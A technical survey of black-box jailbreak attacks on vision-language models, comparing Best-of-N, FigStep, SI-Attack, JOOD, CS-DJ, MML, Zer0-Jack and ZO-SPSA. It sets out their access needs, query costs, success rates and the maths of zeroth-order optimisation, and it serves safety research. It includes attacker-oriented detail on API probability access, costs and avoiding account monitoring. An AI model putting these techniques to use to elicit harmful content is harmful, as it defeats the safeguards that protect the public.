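In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers using the GPT-6 family to remove any request for log probabilities unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none". Reasoning is the text a model writes for itself before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have the "none" setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that they can still return probabilities when reasoning is off. All three accept images, so score access to a current commercial vision-language model probably still exists, but only on models where a developer can turn reasoning off.

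Even if a provider returned probabilities, they would be less useful when the model reasons before answering. The probability that an answer opens with a refusal depends on that reasoning, which can vary between runs. An attacker comparing two images could then see differences in that probability that the pixels did not cause.

The best-known demonstration of a probability-based image attack on a commercial model is Zer0-Jack's test on GPT-4o, which relied on both logit bias and returned log probabilities. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference still listed both options, with a warning that support varies by model. The reference does not specify whether a caller can use them together. OpenAI still listed GPT-4o in early October, but the original May 2024 version was due to shut down on October 23. The demonstration could not run on GPT-6 Astra, which returns no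 log probabilities.

The evidence on other providers is older. Chen and colleagues cited Anthropic as a company whose API did not return logits. Google's API for PaLM 2, an earlier language model, exposed enough information for the attack by Carlini and colleagues before Google added defences. Chen and colleagues say their method cannot directly attack the web versions of commercial models.

### What published "black-box" methods require

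The table compares six methods that do not use the target's weights, or do not use its gradients. One of them, Best-of-N (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*), shows the model a written request in one random visual style after another until an answer complies. Another, ZO-SPSA (Guan, Jin and Wang), adjusts the pixels of one image by comparing scores.

| Method | What the attacker needs from the target | Queries to the target | What else the attacker needs |
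|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | One answer, with no feedback | 1 per request | Nothing |
| UltraBreak | No feedback while preparing the image | None during preparation | The weights of an open surrogate and a small set of requests with target answers |
| Best-of-N | Output text | Up to 7,200 per request | A judge after every try |
| MAMJ | Output text | Many during training, then two rounds per request | A judge, an image generator and a trainable 32-billion-parameter attacking model |
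| Zer0-Jack | Logits or probabilities for a chosen opening | 98 for each pass over a 224 × 224 image | On GPT-4o, a text prompt from an earlier attack |
| ZO-SPSA | The probability of chosen harmful text | 50,000 forward passes per image | A small set of harmful texts |

ZO-SPSA needs more access than the term "black-box" implies. Its objective is the log probability of harmful texts selected beforehand, which an attacker who sees only the target's answers cannot calculate. Guan and colleagues nevertheless describe an attacker who works through "input-output interactions without model knowledge". They tested the method on three open models running on their own hardware, where they could obtain the probability of any text.

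The query counts are not directly comparable because ZO-SPSA uses its 50,000 passes on one image meant for many requests, while Best-of-N starts a new search for each request. If an attacker used the ZO-SPSA image on 1,000 requests, the average would be 50 passes per request. Hughes and colleagues tested Best-of-N on 159 requests, which could take up to 1,144,800 queries to each model, although each search stops early if it succeeds.

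The table also lists access and resources separately. MAMJ needs only text from the target, so it can be used against almost any service. But each training example requires a call to the attacking model, the image generator, the target and the judge, and the attacker then has to update the language part of a 32-billion-parameter model. UltraBreak instead depends on its effect carrying over from the surrogate to the target.

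### Conditions that papers seldom state

Besides access to weights or probabilities, a method can depend on the attacker's budget, because a number of queries that is trivial to pay for on a cheap model could be a real obstacle on an expensive one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50. If each query used 1,000 input tokens, including the image, and 500 output tokens, including any reasoning, a full Best-of-N search of 7,200 tries would cost $252 on GPT-6 Astra and $2.52 on GPT-6 Luna, before the attacker paid for a judge. Chen and colleagues spent about $0.80 per request on GPT-4o.

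Newer OpenAI models also don't support requesting several answers to one input, so getting 50 answers to the same image takes 50 separate requests. OpenAI returns errors if traffic rises too fast, which can make a long search take longer. Even without a provider's rate limits, ZO-SPSA took between 10.3 and 29.5 hours to optimise an image, depending on the model.

Some methods assume the attacker can set the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Best-of-N used a temperature of 1, which lets the answers vary, while the blank-image study used 0, which makes them as repeatable as possible. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, so an attacker can send it the same image repeatedly but can't adjust the randomness to suit the attack.

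### Filters, instructions and accompanying text

Tests often leave out protections that surround a model in a finished product. Hughes and colleagues turned off an optional safety filter in Google's Gemini API, reasoning that someone who wanted to misuse the model would do the same. That makes sense for an attacker with their own API account, but not for someone using another company's app, where the developer decides whether the filter is on. OpenAI's API has a similar option that lets the caller have inputs and answers scored or blocked. OpenAI also blocks some requests itself, so leaving that option off does not remove every safeguard. The blank-image study tested models with no input or output filters.

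Control of the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, varies in the same way. Peláez-González and colleagues explain that vendors hide it from users because changing it is another way to jailbreak a model, but someone who calls OpenAI's API directly can write their own. Hughes and colleagues adjusted the system prompt when they attacked Cygnet, a specially protected text model from Gray Swan. Guan and colleagues ran their open models without any added system prompt. A product with carefully written instructions might refuse more often than the same model in either test.

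Most methods also assume that the attacker can choose the text sent with the image. MAMJ writes new text for every request. Best-of-N uses the same short text each time, but that text still has to direct the model to the request inside the image. Zer0-Jack used a prompt from a text jailbreak in its GPT-4o test, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it would need far more iterations without one. An app that describes photographs might attach a fixed question to every upload, so that users control only the image. Success rates measured with freely chosen text would be a poor guide to the risk there.

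### What happens to the pixels

An attacker who makes small pixel changes needs to know whether those changes will remain when the image reaches the model. OpenAI's API lets the caller choose among several levels of image detail, and Hughes and colleagues used the low-detail option for GPT-4o. Someone using another person's app may not be able to choose the level and may not know how the app resizes the image.

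ZO-SPSA depends on even finer control. It estimates a slope by comparing two images that differ from the current one by random amounts of around 0.0001, on the usual colour scale from 0 to 1. Neighbouring colour values in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.0039 apart, so saving the two test images as ordinary files would round away their differences, and both would receive the same score. Guan and colleagues could avoid this because they passed numbers directly to models on their own machine. An attacker who uploads files would need much larger test steps, which make the slope estimate less exact.

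The provider can also change how a model processes images during an attack. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, and three days later fixed a bug that had made them worse at understanding images. OpenAI advised developers to rerun their image evaluations. An attacker who had tuned an image during those three days would also have had to retest it.

### Judges and accounts

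Output-only searches need a judge that the attacker can call as often as the target. In Best-of-N, GPT-4o graded each answer, and the researchers then checked every answer it flagged. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a search of 7,200 failed tries will produce about seven false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is over 99.9%. Without the second check, a search that stopped at the first flagged answer would therefore almost always end without a real success. A human attacker could read seven flagged answers in a few minutes, but an automated attack on thousands of requests would need a better judge. If the judge is a commercial model, a second provider also receives the harmful requests and answers.

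Finally, the attacker needs an account that stays open. OpenAI asks developers to attach an anonymised identifier for each user so it can detect people who may be breaking its rules. Thousands of disallowed requests from one user could attract attention long before a search finished.

Researchers may work under easier conditions than attackers. Chen and colleagues thank OpenAI and Google for API credits, and three of the Best-of-N researchers were at Anthropic, whose models they tested. Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's approval before they extracted the final layers of its models. These connections don't show that a provider relaxed its monitoring for the jailbreak tests. But an attacker who loses an account partway through a search has to open another, and a query count doesn't include that extra work.

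## How far do fixed and random image changes get without any learning?

An attacker who sees only the model's answers can change the image at random and try again after each refusal, or apply one kind of change, such as shuffling or mirroring, to every request. Neither method requires training anything or working out how to improve an image.

### Random changes, repeated until one works

Best-of-N, which Hughes and colleagues published in December 2024, varies images at random. For each attempt, it writes the request on a new image, randomly choosing the image's dimensions, the coloured blocks in the background, and the font, size, colour and position of the text. It doesn't use the results of earlier attempts, so its choices don't improve over time.

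The 159 requests came from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The researchers also ran a text version, which randomly scrambles letters and changes capitalization in the typed request. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of both versions after 7,200 attempts.

| Model | Images (%) | Text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 88 | 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46 | 61 |
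| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33 | 77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25 | 48 |

The text version of the attack succeeded more often than the image version on every model, but this doesn't show that image inputs are safer than text inputs. The text version garbles the words, which may disguise them, while the image version leaves the spelling intact. Hughes and colleagues used a fairly lenient standard for success. They counted any answer with information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete, though they describe most of the successes as comprehensive.

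Their paper contains two conflicting success rates for image attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The main result is 33% after 7,200 attempts, but a later passage has 56%, apparently after only 500. Extra attempts cannot lower the success rate, so one of these must be wrong. The 33% fits another table, which has 31.6% after 6,000 attempts. The 56% is probably a misplaced text result, since text attacks on the same model reached 56.6% after 500 attempts.

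The 56% appears in a comparison with plain resampling, for which the researchers sent each request 500 times as the same picture of white text on a black background. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no harmful answers in what amounts to 79,500 attempts, so a plain picture's average success rate on that model is very likely below 1 in 26,500. Even at that rate, 7,200 plain attempts per request would reach an ASR of 27% at most, and probably much less. On every model, the ASR rose faster with random changes than with plain resampling.

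The changes also help when the model's answers vary little. At a temperature of 0, the text version's ASR fell by 0.7 to 27.7 points, depending on the model. The image version showed a similar pattern. Changing the input evidently supplies much of the variety the search depends on.

### Why thousands of attempts succeed

Best-of-N draws each picture afresh, so its attempts on a request are independent, and the earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^N, applies. If a random picture succeeds with probability p = 0.0001, the chance of at least one success in N = 7,200 attempts is

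$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{7200} \approx 0.51$$

If a model resists 99.99% of these pictures, an attacker who makes 7,200 attempts still has about a 50% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. With 72,000 attempts, that chance rises above 99.9%.

Averaged over many requests, success rises more slowly. Hughes and colleagues found that their results roughly followed a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

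The researchers fitted the constants a and b separately for each model and type of input. Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line, so they could use ordinary linear regression. The constant b determines how much it helps to make more attempts. If b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts roughly halve −log(ASR), which is the same as taking the square root of the ASR. An ASR of 25% would rise to 50% after one tenfold increase, 71% after a second and 84% after a third.

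In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used the Best-of-N data to confirm that the failure rate on each request falls exponentially, as expected. They traced the much slower power-law decline in the average failure rate to differences in difficulty between requests.

A made-up example shows the effect. Divide the requests into four equal groups, with success probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 per attempt.

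| Attempts | One request with p = 0.001 | Average of the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 19% |
| 100 | 10% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 68% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 91% |

The single request goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding within two or three tenfold increases. The average success rate rises by about 25 points with each increase, mainly because the next group of requests starts to succeed.

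Real requests have a continuous range of difficulty. Let f(p) be the density of requests with success probability p, and suppose that near zero it behaves like Cp^(b−1) for some constant C. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is then

$$1-\text{ASR} = \int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp \;\approx\; \int_0^\infty e^{-Np}\,C p^{\,b-1}\,dp \;=\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}$$

where Γ(b) is the gamma function, which is just a number once b is fixed. Only the density near zero matters, because the easier requests have already succeeded. When the ASR is close to 1, −log(ASR) is almost equal to 1 − ASR, so this is the power law that Hughes and colleagues fitted. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, under mild conditions: a power law in N requires a density of this shape near zero. A smaller b means that more of the requests are very hard.

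The theory also explains an exception, Llama 3 8B, on which the text version of Best-of-N improved faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every request to that model succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so no group of very hard requests slowed the average down. However, the proof concerns large N, where the ASR approaches 100%, and doesn't by itself explain why the curve also fits image results of 25% or 33%.

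### Forecasting from fewer attempts

A reliable power law would let a developer estimate the risk from a long attack by running a short one. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the ASR at 7,200. For images, the forecasts missed by 6.3 percentage points on average. They tended to be too low for the models that were easiest to break.

One reason is that the researchers' simulation of repeated runs treated any request that had not yet succeeded as impossible, although some would have succeeded with more attempts. When they gave each of these requests a small chance of success, several text forecasts improved, but the image forecasts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were too high by 32 and 26 points. The result depends on probabilities too small to measure in 1,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues suggest that Best-of-N may eventually succeed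 on every request, but the data cannot show whether it would, because 7,200 failures are too few to distinguish a request with no chance of success from one with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt.

Schaeffer and colleagues propose fitting the distribution of p and then calculating the curve from it. On simulated data, where they knew the true value of b, this cut the relative error in b by about a factor of ten compared with fitting the curve directly.

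### Do the winning pictures work again?

Hughes and colleagues sent each successful input another 100 times. At temperature 1, the images produced harmful answers 25% of the time on average, from 16% on GPT-4o to 32% on GPT-4o mini. The figure of about 20% in the paper's summary covers text, images and audio together. The researchers conclude that Best-of-N exploits randomness and does not find inputs that reliably produce harmful answers.

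Even so, 25% is high enough that some pictures must be much more effective than others, and Best-of-N finds them by luck. If every picture had the same 1 in 10,000 chance of success with a given request, one that worked once would work again only once in 10,000 tries.

The wording inside an image can matter more than the image's appearance. In a further test, the researchers put an optimised jailbreak text before each request. After 6,000 attempts, this raised the image ASR from 31.6% to 70.3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 54.1% to 81.8% on GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Flash needed only three attempts to match its earlier result. The images varied less than in the earlier test because the researchers had to fix the size and position of the longer text to make it fit.

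### FigStep, the usual point of comparison

Other methods apply the same kind of change to every request. Researchers often compare them with FigStep (Gong et al., 2023), which presents the request as a heading in an image, above an empty numbered list. The typed text asks the model to complete the list and doesn't mention the harmful subject.

Two teams ran FigStep on the same 500 requests from SafeBench, the benchmark Gong and colleagues released with it, and got different results. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models via Shuffle Inconsistency*, measured an ASR of 11.8% on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 43.4% on Qwen-VL-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Large Vision-Language Models Through Multi-Modal Linkage*, measured 33.0%, 16.6% and 92.6% on the same models, respectively.

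The teams used different versions of GPT-4o and Claude, and different judges that both scored answers from 1 to 5. Zhao and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 as success. Wang and colleagues counted only a 5, yet reported the higher ASR on two of the three models. Reported ASRs for the same attack differ by up to 49 points, so a method that scores 60% in one paper is not necessarily better than one that scores 40% in another.

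### Rearranging the image and text

Zhao and colleagues' SI-Attack cuts the image into blocks and shuffles them, and also shuffles the words of the typed text. A judge scores the answer, and if the score is below 4, the attacker shuffles again, up to ten times. The idea is that a model can still piece together a jumbled request, while its safety training has mostly covered requests in their normal order. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused less often as they shuffled an image into more tiles, which fits this explanation.

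On MM-SafetyBench, SI-Attack raised the ASR from 20.8% to 68.6% on GPT-4o and from 7.5% to 47.2% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On another set of 750 requests, Claude's ASR rose only from 0.4% to 10.3%. Zhao and colleagues guess that a filter outside the model caught explicit words in the typed text of those requests.

The researchers also tested the parts separately on GPT-4o, using MM-SafetyBench's requests about illegal activity.

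| Input | Attempts per request | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unshuffled | 1 | 13.4 |
| Image and text shuffled | 1 | 28.9 |
| Only image shuffled | Up to 10 | 35.1 |
| Only text shuffled | Up to 10 | 67.0 |
| Image and text shuffled | Up to 10 | 80.4 |

With one attempt each, shuffling both parts added about 15 points. Most of the remaining rise from the first row to the last came from repeated attempts. Comparing those two rows overstates the effect of shuffling, because the unshuffled input apparently had only one attempt.

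The effect of shuffling the image is especially unclear. Shuffling only the image reached an ASR of 35.1%, but with up to ten attempts per request. If every unshuffled request had a 13.4% chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts would reach 76%. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, but it could easily exceed 35%. The researchers also used ChatGPT-3.5 as the judge both to guide the search and to score the results, so its mistakes may have inflated the ASR.

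### Blending two pictures

A picture can also become unfamiliar when something unrelated is mixed into it. Jeong, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Playing the Fool*, call their version JOOD. It starts with a picture of a harmful object and blends it with a picture of something ordinary:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\, x_{\text{other}} + (1-\alpha)\, x_{\text{harmful}}$$

At α = 0 the harmful picture is unchanged, and at α = 1 it has disappeared. The typed text makes the same request about both objects without naming either. JOOD also involves repeated attempts, since the attacker tries n ordinary pictures at m values of α and so sends n × m inputs for each request.

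On GPT-4V, the first version of GPT-4 to accept images, JOOD reached an ASR of 63% for requests about bombs and explosives. For requests about hacking, its ASR was 42 points higher than FigStep's. Both results are for single categories that the researchers chose to highlight, so they are weak evidence about harmful requests in general.

Jeong and colleagues attribute the effect to the model's uncertainty. GPT-4V was less certain when judging malicious intent in blended inputs than in the originals. The blended pictures also produced noticeably different vectors in a vision encoder. Both findings are consistent with safety training that doesn't extend to unusual pictures, but neither shows that the uncertainty caused the harmful answers.

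### Many pictures in one frame

Contrasting Subimage Distraction Jailbreaking (CS-DJ) combines many pictures into one image. In *Distraction is All You Need for Multimodal Large Language Model Jailbreaking*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) use a small language model to split the harmful request into several smaller questions. They then turn each question into a picture of text and surround these pictures with unrelated photographs.

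To choose the photographs, they use CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as vectors in the same space. Let v(·) be an item's CLIP vector and cos the cosine similarity, which is higher for more closely related items. The j-th photograph for a request q is the one that minimises

$$\cos\big(v(q), v(I)\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{j-1}\cos\big(v(I_i), v(I)\big)$$

over the photographs I in a large collection. Each choice is therefore as unlike the request and the earlier photographs as possible. The calculation doesn't involve the target model, so the attacker can prepare the whole image before sending anything.

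CS-DJ averaged an ASR of 52.4% on 750 requests across four commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Flash), compared with about 10% for HADES, an earlier attack that uses a single harmful picture. Its success depended heavily on the subject of the request, ranging on GPT-4o from 15% for requests about harming animals to 71% for financial ones.

Yang and colleagues think that a complicated image overloads the model and weakens its defences. In their tests, the complexity of the pictures mattered more than what they showed. But CS-DJ also splits up the request and adds typed instructions that give the model a role and several tasks, so the gap between CS-DJ and HADES doesn't measure the effect of the photographs alone.

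### Encoded and mirrored text

Multi-Modal Linkage (MML), an attack by Wang and colleagues, disguises the writing in a typographic image like FigStep's. It may mirror or rotate the image, swap the harmful words for harmless ones, or write the request in Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The typed text includes instructions for recovering the original and places the task inside a fictional story.

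On SafeBench, GPT-4o's ASR was between 96% and 98% for all four disguises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ASR was lower and varied more between disguises. It was 69.4% for mirrored text but only 22.4% for Base64, perhaps because Anthropic had trained the model against Base64 attacks, as Wang and colleagues suggest. The 99.4% in the paper's abstract is GPT-4o's ASR for a fifth disguise, which replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet.

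The researchers also added the parts of MML one at a time, using mirrored text and GPT-4o.

| Version | ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| FigStep | 34.0 |
| Mirrored text, no story | 75.2 |
| Story, no mirroring | 89.8 |
| Mirrored text and story | 96.2 |
| Mirrored text, story and a hint for decoding | 97.6 |

Mirroring the image and including instructions for undoing it raised FigStep's success rate by 41 points. The story raised it by 56 points without mirroring, and adding mirroring raised it by only 6 more. The typed story alone therefore produces almost all of the combined gain, though a reader who saw only the final 97.6% could easily credit the image.

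### The same methods on models from 2026

Most of these results are for models from 2023 and 2024. *PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) tested MML and CS-DJ on newer ones. It used open models to prepare the attacks, then sent the same 1,100 examples of each method to six commercial models.

| Model | MML (%) | CS-DJ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.0 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.6 | 83.2 |
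| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.2 | 77.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.8 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4 | 66.2 |

MML almost stopped working between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, while CS-DJ's success rate hardly changed, so whatever Anthropic did to block disguised text gave little protection against crowded images. MML's average success rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro combines very different results by subject, from under 1% for privacy requests to 94% for a category the researchers call decision and cognitive risks.

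The absolute figures are less reliable. A single automated judge scored all the answers, and newer models often give long replies that are mostly harmless but contain some harmful content, which are hard to classify. Gallivanone and colleagues therefore advise treating the rates as relative. They also counted empty replies, which probably came from content filters, as failed attacks. CS-DJ's ASR is higher here than it was on GPT-4o, but the judge and the requests are different, so the increase isn't evidence that newer models are weaker.

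### Pictures compared with equivalent text

None of these experiments shows whether a picture works better than the same trick in words. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML, pairs visual attacks with text versions and tests both on six models using HarmBench requests.

One visual attack writes the request in a cipher of invented symbols and supplies the key as a second image. Its text version uses nonsense words and a typed key. Another attack replaces a harmful object in a scene with an innocent one, and a third does the same with a harmful word in a picture, such as a book title. In both, the model has to infer the original from its surroundings. The researchers compare these two attacks with text in which a harmless word stands in for the harmful one. The last attack asks the model to solve analogy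 riddles, in pictures or in words, whose answers supply the missing parts of the request.

Three models judged each answer. The researchers used the majority verdict, or the lowest score if there was no majority, and counted only full compliance as success. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) with up to five attempts.

| Model | Cipher: image / text (%) | Object replaced: image (%) | Word replaced: image (%) | Replacement: text (%) | Riddle: image / text (%) |
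|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.9 / 10.7 | 4.1 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 13.8 / 39.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.5 / 89.3 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 58.8 | 52.2 / 67.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.2 / 5.7 | 11.5 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 13.2 / 24.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.2 / 86.8 | 35.6 | 51.5 | 29.5 | 29.6 / 51.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 87.4 / 84.9 | 41.1 | 58.1 | 39.0 | 38.4 / 62.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.5 / 15.1 | 45.6 | 48.6 | 19.0 | 6.3 / not reported |

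Azulay and colleagues emphasise the cipher's result on Claude Haiku 4.5, where the image version succeeded almost four times as often as the text version. They conclude that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to images. That result isn't typical of the 23 comparisons in the table, where the image version has the higher ASR in 11 and the text version in 12. Text riddles had a higher ASR than visual ones on every model that has results for both. Some of the differences are also tiny, such as the 2.5-point gap for the cipher on GPT-5.2, which amounts to about four requests.

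The new attacks don't always beat older ones. FigStep, an older attack, had a 45.9% success rate on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 40.9% for the visual cipher. FigStep also reached 49.1% on Qwen3-VL-235B but never exceeded 12% on the other four models, so a fixed image change that works well on one model may be nearly useless on another.

Some of the visual attacks, especially the riddles, failed because the model misunderstood the picture. Azulay and colleagues warn that such attacks may become more effective as models get better at interpreting images. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the visual cipher succeeded 15.1% of the time with one attempt, so part of its 40.9% success rate comes from having five encodings to try.

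## How can one image be optimised using only queries?

When an attacker tries random changes and sees only whether each image succeeds, the failures don't show which images came close. If the target model also returns a number that measures how close each image came, the attacker can keep adjusting one image in whatever direction improves that number. Zeroth-order optimisation does this by comparing function values, without gradients. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea back to the 1950s.

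The attacks below try to minimise a loss function f(x), the negative log probability of a chosen answer when the model receives image x. Few commercial services return enough information to calculate this loss.

### Measuring a slope with two queries

Suppose the image has d colour values, and let g be the gradient, the list of d slopes that the attacker cannot see. The attacker draws a random direction u, a list of d numbers with a total length of 1, and has the model score two images, one a small distance h along u and the other the same distance the opposite way. A Taylor expansion gives both scores:

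$$f(x \pm hu) = f(x) \pm h\,(g\cdot u) + \tfrac{h^2}{2}\,u^{\top}Hu \pm O(h^3)$$

H holds the second derivatives, which describe how the loss curves. Subtracting one score from the other cancels f(x) and the curvature term, and dividing by 2h leaves the slope along u:

$$\frac{f(x+hu)-f(x-hu)}{2h} = g\cdot u + O(h^2)$$

A positive slope means that the loss rises along u, so the attacker should move the other way. Multiplying the slope by u turns it into an estimate of the gradient, and the attacker then moves the image against that estimate by a step size α:

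$$\hat g = \frac{f(x+hu)-f(x-hu)}{2h}\,u \approx (g\cdot u)\,u, \qquad x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\hat g$$

This is the two-point estimator. To find its average, write (g·u)u as uuᵀg. If u comes from the unit sphere with all directions equally likely, each of its entries is as often positive as negative whatever the others are, so the average of uᵢuⱼ is zero for two different entries. The squares of the d entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, which must be 1/d. Therefore

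$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] \approx \mathbb{E}[uu^{\top}]\,g = \frac{g}{d}$$

On average, the estimate points in the right direction but is d times too short. *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) multiplies it by d to correct this. Chen and colleagues leave this factor out of Zer0-Jack but still call their estimator unbiased. The estimator is in fact biased, but the omission is harmless because a larger α has the same effect as multiplying by d.

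The gradient estimate is inaccurate if the distance h is too large, because the loss does not change linearly between the two images, or too small, because rounding errors outweigh the difference between the scores. On MiniGPT-4, Zer0-Jack's attack success rate (ASR) was 95% with h = 0.0001, but 43% with h = 0.01 and 11% with h = 0.000001.

### The cost of 150,528 dimensions

At d = 150,528, the number of colour values in a 224 × 224 image, two random directions are "almost always almost orthogonal", as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) puts it. A formula in *Symmetric Grothendieck inequality* (2020) gives the average size of the cosine between a random direction and the gradient:

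$$\mathbb{E}\,|\cos(u,g)| = \frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\big((d+1)/2\big)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}} \approx 0.002$$

That is an angle of about 89.9 degrees, so a short step along the random direction lowers the loss about 0.2% as much as a step of the same length along the gradient.

Averaging over b random directions improves the estimate, raising the cosine to roughly 1/√(1 + (d − 1)/b). Reaching a cosine of 0.5 takes about 50,000 directions, or 100,000 queries, for a single step. With about 300,000 queries, the attacker could measure the slope of every colour value separately. Attackers usually prefer to take many steps based on poorer estimates.

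Changing how the random directions are chosen helps little. Ma and Huang (2025), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization*, prove that directions of fixed length, such as points on a sphere or lists of +1s and −1s, give the smallest possible error. Gaussian directions, whose length varies, do worse, but at d = 150,528 the difference in variance is only about one part in 75,000.

The number of steps generally grows in proportion to d, but an attack may succeed long before the optimisation is finished. Liu and colleagues used one zeroth-order method to make the image classifier Inception V3 mislabel six pictures, which took between 50 and 7,640 queries per picture. Any wrong label counted as success, whereas a jailbreak has to make a whole sequence of tokens likely, and the answer that follows has to be harmful.

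### Zer0-Jack's patches

Zer0-Jack optimises a separate image for each request, starting from an ordinary picture and changing it to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Because an image has so many dimensions, the method divides a 224 × 224 image into 49 patches of 32 × 32 pixels and changes one patch at a time. For each patch, it draws a random direction, sends two queries, estimates the slope and updates the patch. After the last patch, it starts again from the first.

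Estimating the gradient within one patch has no advantage over using the full image if the gradient is spread evenly over the 49 patches. Chen and colleagues argue that it greatly reduces the estimation error, because a patch has only 3,072 colour values, about 2% of the total. Inside a patch, the average cosine between a random direction and the patch's own part of the gradient is about 0.014, seven times as high as for the full image. With an even spread, however, that part is one seventh as long as the whole gradient, which cancels the gain.

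The same result follows from the expected fall in the loss. For a small α, a step lowers the loss by about α(g·u)², so progress depends on the average squared slope. Let gᵢ be the part of the gradient in patch i and m = d/49 the number of values in a patch. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(g\cdot u)^2] = \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{d}}_{\text{whole image}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(g_i\cdot u)^2] = \frac{\lVert g_i\rVert^2}{m} = \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2/49}{d/49} = \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{d}}_{\text{one patch, even gradient}}$$

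The expected progress per pair of queries is the same either way. Even if the gradient is steeper in some patches than in others, a pass that visits every patch once still averages ‖g‖²/d. An attacker could save queries by visiting the steep patches more often, but Zer0-Jack does not do this. Any other saving must come from larger or better-suited steps, for instance because the loss curves less in the patches that matter most.

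Research on training language models supports this. In *Elucidating Subspace Perturbation in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2025) studied several ways of restricting random directions, including to one block of variables at a time. They proved that when the restriction is chosen at random, the methods have the same average value of a quantity that governs how fast the optimisation converges. With blocks, this quantity varied more around its average, so deliberately picking good blocks could help. In their tests on the language model OPT-13B, updating one block at a time made each step up to 2.77 times as fast because the computer moved less data, and the number of steps needed stayed about the same.

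Chen and colleagues found that patches raised Zer0-Jack's success rate, and that 32 × 32 patches worked better than the smaller and larger sizes they tried. But patches also improved their white-box attack, which uses exact gradients and so has no estimation error to reduce. The number of updates may explain part of the gain. A pass over 49 patches makes 49 updates, while a pass over the whole image makes one, so if both versions ran for the same number of passes, the patch version made 49 times as many updates.

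The total number of queries is also uncertain. Zer0-Jack needed 55 iterations per image on average. That is 5,390 queries if an iteration is a full pass over the patches, but only 110 if it is one patch update, which is barely enough to visit every patch once.

### Zer0-Jack's results

For the main test, Chen and colleagues took 100 requests from a public set of harmful instructions and paired each with a random photograph. They used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

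| Model | Original photograph (%) | Random noise image (%) | White-box attack (%) | Zer0-Jack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, 7B | 11 | 10 | 93 | 95 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 1 | 0 | 91 | 90 |
| INF-MLLM1, 7B | 1 | 0 | 86 | 88 |
| MiniGPT-4, 70B | 13 | 12 | Out of memory | 92 |

Optimising the image raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 79 to 89 percentage points over the original photograph. Random noise images worked no better than photographs, so the optimisation must be responsible for the increase. Zer0-Jack and the white-box attack differed by only one or two requests, too few to rank them. Text attacks did much worse, reaching an ASR of at most 22%, although the researchers had prepared some of them on a different model.

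On 168 requests from MM-SafetyBench, Zer0-Jack's ASR was between 95.8% and 98.2%, but the original pictures already reached 14.3% to 41.2%. Some of these requests are fairly mild. Given the original pictures, MiniGPT-4 complied with 11 of 15 requests about political lobbying and 2 of 10 about illegal activity.

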